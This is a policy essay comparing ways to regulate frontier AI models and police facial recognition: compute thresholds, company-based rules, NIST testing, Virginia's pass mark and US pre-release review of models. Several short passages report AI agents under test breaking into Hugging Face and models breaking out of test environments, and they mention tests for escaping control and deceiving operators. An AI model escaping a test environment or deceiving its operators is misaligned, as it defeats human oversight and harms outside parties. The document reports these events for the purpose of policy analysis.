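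| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but spending is a better guide to how much frontier work it does. Three hypothetical companies, each of which has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations, show how much the choice between revenue and spending matters.

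The first company has no revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. Under the June draft, it would have had no obligations. Under the FRONTIER Act, it must publish model reports and report incidents, but it is still exempt from the framework and the audit because the second tier requires both revenue and spending. The sponsors have only partly closed this gap, and a company with patient investors could stay in it for years.

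The second company has earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over the same period. Its revenue is far too low to meet California's test, but it counts as a large developer under the federal bill, which has a revenue floor of only $50 million over three years.

The third company is a retailer with $20 billion in yearly sales that has spent $400 million on AI. California would treat it as a large frontier developer, but under the FRONTIER Act it would have only the basic duties. Adding a spending test therefore protects big companies for which frontier AI is a sideline. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the act's sponsors, said that not every AI developer should be regulated in the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

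The drafters anticipated some ways to get around the compute and company-size criteria. A company must include its affiliates' revenue and spending, and spending counts regardless of how the company's accountants record it. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good answers.

The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must also choose the levels that best cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training. These two rules can conflict. If a new method let developers build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, covering them would require lowering the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

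The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties in the areas it covers, and Trahan's summary says this provision targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

### The case for regulating the company

A rival proposal would leave models out of the definition. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to large AI developers because of what the companies are and do. Ball, who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, has long criticized compute thresholds. He and Ramakrishnan accept rough proxies in law, but think training compute is becoming a worse one.

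Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering. The model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing power. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

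Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below 10^26. They cite a Microsoft paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure may be wrong. If it is right, by the formula above, OpenAI would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, roughly four times as many as in the worked example. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, but the compute used for it would have had to be enormous to make up the difference.

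Changes in training also make operations harder to count. By 2025, industry observers thought that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning accounted for 10 to 20 percent of all training operations. At that share, the 400-billion-parameter model in the example would cross the American threshold, so Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore everything after pre-training is harder to defend than it was in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work should count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether every later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. Legislators could answer these questions, but each state might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer the answers that kept them below the threshold.

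### Risks in training and internal use

Their second argument is that some dangers don't come from the properties of any one model, which would be true even if everyone could count compute perfectly. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it. It might also combine dozens of small models, each below the threshold, into one system.

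A model may also become dangerous during training, and it can cause harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during the test, a rule that took effect only when customers got access would have applied too late. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that laws should cover what companies do internally, though a model-based law could do that too if its duties began with training.

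Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how the American government regulates medicines and banks. It approves medicines one product at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as companies, because careless management can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A safe chatbot may become unsafe within months because users find a new way around its safeguards or because the company connects it to new tools.

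As an illustration, they draft a law that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it sets no threshold for operations or revenue. The invented company with $3 billion of spending and no sales would be fully covered if it spent $1.5 billion in each of two years, but it would never be covered if it spent exactly $1 billion in each of three.

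Company-based rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the state laws, a developer has to decide whether an update is big enough to require another report. A covered company could instead report at fixed intervals on any significant new abilities it had found in its models, and also before taking a major step, whether it called that step a new release, an update or a change to the surrounding software.

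Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider applying the law to developers whose models have dangerous abilities. They reject this for now, partly because it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Thresholds based on compute and spending avoid this problem because they apply regardless of what a model can do.

In practice, the American laws lie between the two approaches. They use compute to identify developers, then impose duties on company matters such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this combination as a sensible intermediate step, but it leaves a gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, OpenAI could be a very large developer because of its biggest models, while the bill's required framework has to cover only its "frontier" models. A later equivalent of o1-mini could fall outside the framework even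 though the law covered OpenAI.

### Small developers and downloadable models

Regulating only large companies would miss any dangerous models built by small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this problem and call it perhaps more concerning than the risk of firms hiding their spending in subsidiaries, which courts and banking regulators already know how to handle. They also assume that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than the models do. That is probably true of the biggest spenders, but DeepSeek went from obscurity to worldwide attention within a few weeks.

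DeepSeek is also a problem for compute thresholds. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek published R1, a similar reasoning model. It built R1 on its earlier model V3, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. This leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, but that training would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3's for the total to reach even the EU threshold.

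R1 shows that an operation count can put models of similar ability on opposite sides of a threshold, which is a serious weakness in a filter meant to decide which models get examined. R1 wasn't necessarily dangerous enough to need regulating. OpenAI and Google had models of similar or greater ability, and a law aimed only at the most extreme risks might rightly have ignored all of them. EU officials can partly remedy the filter's weakness by designating models below the threshold, but the three American states define a frontier model by the operation count alone.

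DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Company-based regulation suits such models poorly because its main advantage is that a regulator can supervise a developer continuously as the risks change. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, the developer can't monitor how they use it, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. Rules that apply before release can still help. The FRONTIER Act, for example, treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report.

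Downloading also changes who can afford to build a capable model. The developer of an open-weight model may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, while a start-up can fine-tune a copy for a tiny fraction of that. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, while using less would have produced only a derivative of the old one. The FRONTIER Act's definitions include no separate figure for fine-tuning. They count the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so it isn't clear whether a ten-person firm that slightly alters a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer. If it does, the law burdens the kind of small company that the threshold was meant to spare. If it doesn't, the firm could remove the model's safeguards without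 having any obligations to the government.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. They think company regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers will keep running into risks nobody has seen before. For models behind the frontier, they recommend investing heavily in protecting essential services from AI-assisted attacks. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

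Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures as compute becomes less reliable. Counting users would catch widely used models, and testing ability would catch the most capable ones. But a regulator would need access to a strong model below the compute threshold before tests could identify it, and its developer would have no duty to provide that access.

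## The case for approving facial recognition systems by test results

Facial recognition software is much easier to test than a frontier model. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a laboratory that knows the answer can count the software's mistakes. Supporters of approval by test results want governments to use those counts to decide which systems police may use. They argue that products sold as "facial recognition" differ so much that one rule for all of them either bans good software or allows bad software.

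NIST's results support the claim that products differ. NIST (2020) compared the one-to-many results of two versions of software from the Japanese company NEC. One prepared templates much faster but missed twenty times as many people. NIST usually found bigger gaps between companies than between versions from one company. A police chief who knows only that a product uses facial recognition, or even that NEC made it, therefore knows little about how often it will fail.

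Officials therefore have to approve a particular version of the software, since one brand name can cover several versions. The argument appeals much more to people who worry about mistakes than to those who object to surveillance itself.

### A federal office modelled on the FDA

Four computer scientists made the best-known proposal of this kind in May 2020. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) called for a US federal office to regulate facial recognition, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. One of the four, Joy Buolamwini, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI. The group's page on the proposal describes a system that would sort the technologies by risk, with guidelines for each level and "redlines" that nobody may cross.

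The FDA already sorts medical devices into three classes with different requirements. Bandages are in the lowest class and need little more than accurate labels and decent manufacturing. Powered wheelchairs are in the middle class and have to meet extra standards. Pacemakers are in the highest class, and a manufacturer generally has to show that its pacemaker is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA also considers the manufacturer's stated purpose for a device, so approval for one purpose doesn't cover all others.

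A hypothetical facial recognition office that followed the FDA model might put phone unlocking in the lowest class and police searches of a mugshot database in the highest. The developer of a police system would then have to prove that it worked for those searches, and might need a separate approval to use the same software for scanning a crowd. This is more demanding than requiring a general accuracy score, because a company couldn't use good results on passport photos to sell software for blurry stills from a shop camera.

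The proposal combines system-by-system approval with redlines, which are category rules. In BusinessWest's *Researchers Call for New Federal Authority to Regulate Facial-recognition Technology*, Learned-Miller, who teaches at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, listed problems with the technology: "breach of privacy, surveillance, unequal performance across subgroups, and profiling." Of these, a laboratory can measure only unequal performance, because the other three depend on what people do with the software. The office would therefore have needed its redlines even if every product were tested well.

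The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while a face recognition test measures whether software sorts photographs correctly. To get evidence as good as the FDA's, an office would have to study what happens when police use a system, which is much harder and more expensive. Congress hasn't created such an office, so lawmakers who want a test have mostly turned to the test NIST already runs.

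### How NIST tests the software

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, tests one-to-one and one-to-many matching separately. Companies, universities and research institutes can all submit software. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* bars anonymous entries, and each developer agrees that NIST will publish the results under its name, so a company can't enter and then hide a poor result.

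According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which describes a related test for video, entry is free and open to developers anywhere in the world. The developer signs the agreement, fits its software to a standard interface so that NIST's programs can run it, checks it with a validation package, encrypts it and sends NIST a download link. The main tests work in much the same way, and NIST runs the software on its own computers with photographs that the developer hasn't seen. In the one-to-many test, NIST (2021) accepted one submission from each developer every four months, which limited how often a company could use the test to tune its product.

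The photographs come from government files. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) describes a one-to-many test whose main collection held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, taken under reasonably controlled conditions. The one-to-one test now covers comparisons including one mugshot with another, mugshots taken at least twelve years apart, visa photos with border photos, and border photos with kiosk photos. Developers get a separate result for each type of comparison, because software that is very accurate on mugshots may be less accurate when the person has aged or turned their head.

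To make the results comparable, NIST fixes the false match rate and measures how many real matches each algorithm then misses. Suppose it has 50 million comparisons of photos of different people and wants a false match rate of one in a million. It sets the threshold so that only the 50 highest similarity scores reach it. It then runs the software on pairs of photos of the same person, and the share that score below the threshold is the false non-match rate. Each algorithm gets its own threshold, so it doesn't matter that developers score similarity on different scales.

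A test's result depends on which people's photos it compares. Software can easily tell a young man from an old woman, so a test full of such pairs would make any product look good. For its tables of false matches by demographic group, NIST compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

For one-to-many tests, NIST searches a gallery both for people who are in it and for people who aren't. For its demographic tables, NIST searched a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photos of 349,746 people, using 858,098 better-quality photos from application offices as the search images.

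NIST publishes one-to-many results both with and without a threshold. NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother illustrates the difference in a set of slides, using an invented search in which the best candidate scores 3.142 and the next scores 2.998. With a threshold of 3.0, the software reports only the best candidate. With a threshold of zero, it lists the eight highest-scoring candidates for a human to review.

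NIST publishes the results online in sortable tables, with separate ones for accuracy with a threshold, accuracy without one, false alarms by group, misses by group, and speed and memory use. It reports error rates for the FRTE but sets no pass mark. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) warns that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. NIST also doesn't test the finished commercial products that contain the algorithms, so a buyer can't be sure that the product on sale performs like the version NIST tested.

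Companies advertise their places in these tables anyway. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in most of the one-to-many scenarios. A high rank helps a buyer choose between products, but the best product on the market may still make too many mistakes for a particular job. Somebody outside NIST has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Why a pass mark must fix the false match rate

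The percentage of correct matches, which lawmakers usually have in mind when they write a pass mark, means little unless they also specify the false match rate. Anyone can raise that percentage by lowering the match threshold, which also lets through more false matches.

Two hypothetical algorithms show how this could go wrong in practice:

| | True matches found at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | True matches found at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
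|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 99.5 percent | 97 percent |
| Algorithm B | 99 percent | 98.5 percent |

If the law requires a system to find 98 percent of true matches but doesn't mention false ones, both developers can report their results at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Both pass, and A looks better. If the law requires 98 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, B passes and A fails. A loses more true matches at the higher threshold needed to meet that rate because it gives many strangers scores close to those of real matches.

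The looser setting would be a disaster for some uses. Suppose police search a gallery of 10,000 people for someone who isn't in it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2022) gives a formula for algorithms that search by making one comparison after another:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(gallery size)

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a search against a database of 10,000 people returns about ten wrong people on average, and nearly every search returns at least one. At 1 in 1,000,000, only about one search in a hundred returns a wrong person. A rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller.

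Police forces can't easily measure such low rates themselves. Photos of 1,000 different people make only 499,500 pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a force testing those pairs would expect half a false match on average, so it would learn almost nothing about the true rate. This is a strong practical argument for a national test, since few buyers have tens of millions of labelled photographs.

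### The 2019 study of race, sex and age

A single false match rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. The most widely cited evidence is NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry at the time. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, in four collections from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. None of the photographs came from social media or surveillance video.

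The files listed each person's age and sex. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) recorded race only for the mugshots, so the researchers used country of birth instead for the other collections. They calculated false positives and false negatives for each group and for both kinds of matching.

In one-to-one matching, the researchers found more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. At a factor of 100, an algorithm that wrongly matches two white men in one comparison out of 100,000 would, at the same threshold, wrongly match two people from the group with more false positives in one comparison out of 1,000. Among algorithms developed in the United States, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

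Some algorithms developed in Asian countries didn't show the same large difference between Asian and white faces. The researchers hadn't studied the causes, but Grother thought more diverse training photos might explain it. He called the result "an encouraging sign". If he's right, developers could correct part of the problem.

The one-to-many results matter more for policing. In tests on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. A false positive can put an innocent woman on a list of suspects. But some algorithms didn't show this disparity, and NIST reported that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

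Both sides of the debate can use these results. Most of the algorithms treated groups differently, which is a good reason not to let police buy whatever they like. But because a minority did much better, there is good reason to think a test could separate them from the rest. The study therefore gives more support to making developers prove their products are fair before police can use them than to a ban based on biased results alone.

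The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argued that higher overall accuracy means smaller differences between groups. The association's members sell the technology, so it has an interest in that reading. NIST's narrower finding was that the fairest algorithms for one-to-many matching were among the most accurate. That doesn't mean every accurate algorithm is fair, so a regulator who tested only overall accuracy could still approve one with a large gap between groups.

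All 189 algorithms are now at least seven years old, and developers have replaced many of them. The results illustrate the kinds of differences a test can find, but they aren't reliable estimates of the error rates of software on sale in 2026.

### Results since then

Misses in one-to-one matching have become rare, at least with reasonably good photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test by March 2026. Even Iris ID's algorithm, which ranked 112th at comparing border photos with each other, missed only 1.08 percent of true matches at a strict false match rate of one in a million.

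That result is good news for anyone who wants accurate software, but it makes a legal pass mark of 98 percent less useful. At least 112 algorithms would pass on those photos, so the mark would exclude the weakest products but wouldn't help a police force choose among the rest.

The leading products also do much better than that in one-to-many searches. In NIST's July 2024 results, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's software missed the right person in 0.15 percent of searches for people in the gallery. Its false positive identification rate was 0.001, meaning that about 10 in every 10,000 searches for people not in the gallery would return somebody. A product could miss thirteen times as many people and still meet a 98 percent requirement.

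False positive rates still differ between groups. In its explanation of the one-to-many tables, updated in December 2025, NIST highlighted a rate for West African women that was about 19 times the rate for East European women, in addition to the roughly 200-fold gap for East Asian women. It also marked a case in which the rate was no more than 3 times that for East European women. These ratios depend partly on the make-up of NIST's gallery, so they are better for comparing algorithms than for predicting how many people a system will wrongly flag in a particular city.

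The one-to-one tables avoid the gallery problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 30 in a million, then gives the best and worst rates for any group and several measures of the gap between them.

Whether an algorithm passes can depend on how the law measures the gap between groups. Imagine four groups of equal size with false match rates of 1, 10, 10 and 100 in a million. The average is about 30 in a million, so this algorithm could be running at NIST's usual setting. Its worst rate is 100 times its best rate, 3.3 times the ordinary average, and 10 times the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together. NIST publishes all three kinds of ratio. A law that allowed "a gap of no more than five" would approve this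 algorithm if it compared the worst rate with the ordinary average, and reject it if it used either of the other two ratios.

False matches and misses also have different causes, which affects whom a regulator should hold responsible. Misses depend heavily on the photograph, according to NIST. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can make very tall or short people harder to recognise. A police force could fix some of this by buying better cameras. False matches between people who look alike happen even with excellent photographs, and NIST says their rate can vary between groups because the developer trained the software on too few faces from some of them. Only the developer can fix that, so a test is particularly useful for false matches.

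### Virginia's 98 percent requirement

Virginia made a NIST test result a condition of police use of facial recognition. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described it as the first state to require a NIST evaluation. Under the version for campus police in the Code of Virginia, an algorithm had to have shown "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report. It also had to show "minimal performance variations across demographics associated with race, skin tone, ethnicity, or gender". Local police and the State Police had the same requirement.

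Virginia's legislators evidently didn't think accurate software was enough by itself, because they set other conditions besides the score. Police could use the technology only for fourteen listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect when they had reasonable suspicion or finding a missing person. They couldn't track somebody's movements in public in real time or use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. An operator who ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour.

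The pass mark left much undecided, and state purchasing officials had to settle some of it. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which contained the list of approved algorithms, explained how they did. They went beyond the statute in one respect by requiring an algorithm to score 98 percent on at least five one-to-one datasets or three one-to-many datasets.

| Decision | Virginia's statute | State purchasing officials, June 2025 |
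|---|---|---|
| Which photographs | One or more relevant NIST datasets | Five one-to-one or three one-to-many datasets |
| Highest miss rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Highest false match rate | No figure | None of their own |
| Largest gap between groups | "Minimal" | No figure |
| How often vendors must show results | Every year | Every year |

The missing false match rate mattered little for one-to-one results, because NIST had already set one when it calculated the misses. The one-to-many results were a bigger problem. The officials used NIST's figures for the top-ranked candidate with a threshold of zero, so an algorithm scored a hit whenever the right person came first on the list. At that threshold, the false positive identification rate is 100 percent by design, so algorithms with very different rates of false alarms could get the same score.

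A reasonable argument for this choice was that Virginia's police mostly needed leads for investigations, and NIST recommends measuring accuracy without a threshold for that purpose. But the choice made the system's safety depend on the human reviewer, whom NIST doesn't test. An algorithm could also qualify on one-to-one results alone, even though a detective with a photo of an unknown suspect needs a one-to-many search.

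Officials and the public could also easily misunderstand the standard. The state's own training summary of the law, from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, described a requirement of 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups", but the statute had no such requirement. An algorithm that scored 99 percent overall and 96 percent for one group would qualify only if officials considered the three-point gap minimal.

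Clearview AI's algorithm was on the approved list. Privacy campaigners object to how Clearview gathered its photographs, which an accuracy test does not address. Supporters of testing could reply that a separate privacy law should cover how companies collect photographs. That is fair where such a law exists, but a legislature that passes only an accuracy requirement may appear to endorse a company whose methods it has never debated.

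The requirement lapsed in July 2026 under an expiry date in the 2022 act, and the older ban on campus police using the technology without a statute's express permission returned. The 2021 act that created the ban also covered local police, according to VPAP (2021), a Virginia group that tracks legislation. It didn't mention the State Police. Virginia has gone from a category rule to approval by test and back in five years, and the State Police now seem to be subject to neither the pass mark nor the older ban.

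### Other ways to use a test in law

Washington State tied permission less closely to test results. Its 2020 law on government use of facial recognition required vendors to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. If a test found a material difference, the vendor had to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce it within 90 days. The law set no pass mark, so a poor result didn't automatically end the contract.

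This approach suits a technology for which nobody has agreed on an acceptable error rate. It also lets outsiders examine the service an agency actually uses, which NIST's test doesn't do. Its weakness is that somebody has to run the tests, and the law relied on outsiders being willing to pay for them. Virginia's approach cost the state very little because NIST had already run its tests.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a Facial Recognition Act in 2022 and again in 2023 that would have made yearly NIST testing a condition of police use. It would also have required warrants and limited which photographs police could search. Neither version became law. Under such a federal requirement, NIST would have gone from publishing measurements for anyone to use to determining which systems every police force in the country could use. Companies would then have had much more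 reason to dispute its choice of photographs and thresholds.

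## The case for approving frontier AI models one at a time

Virginia's legislators could use a face recognition test that NIST had been running for years. No laboratory has an equally settled test for frontier models, but since June 2026 the US government has decided case by case whether some of the most powerful ones may go on general release. Supporters of individual approval accept that officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but they want that examination to decide whether a model is released to the public.

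Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations, which have to apply for access. Because the products share a model, a compute threshold puts both on the same side wherever lawmakers set it, but an official who examines each product can allow general sale of one and restrict the other.

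### Why check before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued for checking models in advance. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Dangerous abilities also spread quickly, because some companies publish their model weights, thieves may steal others, and competitors copy the methods. They recommended compulsory safety standards, registration of developers and possibly licences to release or even train a frontier model.

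The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw. A company that runs a model on its own computers can take it offline within hours, so the public could discover some problems after release without much harm. If a chatbot gives biased answers, for example, the harm mostly stops when the company fixes or removes it. But a hacker who has used a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw after the company switches the model off.

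### From licences to compulsory tests

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license companies that build the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for a law. They wanted an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They also wanted licences for AI used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Developers would have needed procedures for testing models before release and reporting incidents, among other things, but the framework set no test score that a model had to reach.

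Two years later the same senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require testing but not a licence. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the systems' code, training data and weights. A developer that released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

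The testers would estimate how likely each system was to be involved in certain kinds of incident, such as escaping human control, deceiving its operators or helping a foreign adversary build a weapon. Teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to defeat its safeguards. The testers would then give the developer a formal report.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated with the testers could release its model the day after receiving a report that the model was extremely dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the programme to gather evidence first. Within 360 days of the law's passage, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences, and propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might be able to escape their control. The Machine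 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks such systems could destroy civilisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomed the inclusion of nationalisation among the options.

The ban on untested systems applies only when a developer gives access to someone outside the company. A company could therefore use a model internally for months without violating the ban, although it would have to take part in testing once it took steps to start training. Congress hasn't passed the bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

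### How the government began clearing models

The Trump administration turned to individual review in response to one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and described its unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had until then spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security and had concentrated on overriding state AI laws.

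President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to trusted partners. The final order allowed up to 30 days, though some companies had wanted 14.

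Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers were to join the review voluntarily.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to design the process. They had to write a classified test of hacking ability and decide what level of ability would make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form and noted that it was the administration's first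 direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. It is hard to tell which users of a public website are foreign, which may explain why Americans lost access too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this decision turned the voluntary programme into a licensing system in practice, because other developers could see what might happen to them. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the president.

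The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company announced on 26 June but released only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it gave the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and that they had asked for the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

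OpenAI could have refused, but it agreed two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's products off the market, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the decision was.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and didn't publish it. GPT-5.6 had therefore gone through the process about a month before the government finished defining it. The agencies may already have had a working version of the test, but OpenAI announced only that it had shown officials the model's capabilities, not that the model had passed any test.

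On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count the accord among the voluntary measures that the industry and the White House adopted while binding laws stalled in Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

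### What the public knows about the tests

The government has published much less about these decisions than NIST publishes about a face recognition algorithm. The June order's test covers hacking, so it might not flag a model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus. The NSA administers the benchmarks, and the questions and scores are classified.

The test result also determines whether the voluntary process applies, because a model with enough hacking ability becomes a covered frontier model. The government hasn't published a pass mark, which would be a separate figure for the level of danger at which it would ask a company to hold a model back. Two companies with equally capable models therefore can't check whether officials treated them alike.

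It is reasonable to keep hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on a published test and criminals might get ideas from it. NIST also keeps its photographs from developers, but it publishes its method and every company's results. The government could likewise keep the questions secret while publishing the procedure, the deadlines and the reasons for each decision.

A company has few ways to challenge a decision it disagrees with. OpenAI formally chose to limit its own release, so it had no government decision to appeal. Anthropic faced an export control, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. Companies can then mainly appeal within the Commerce Department or claim that the government has violated the Constitution. The Center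 for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

### Three ways to write approval into law

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed giving the government 45 days of access to new frontier models, 15 days more than the June order allows. Lau and colleagues report that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, including Warner's. Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that month. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

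On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private independent verification organisations would do the checking.

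Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have taken a different approach in the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

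The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties and that states could pass stronger laws. Jacobs argued that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Testing before internal use partly addresses that complaint, but it might not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test.

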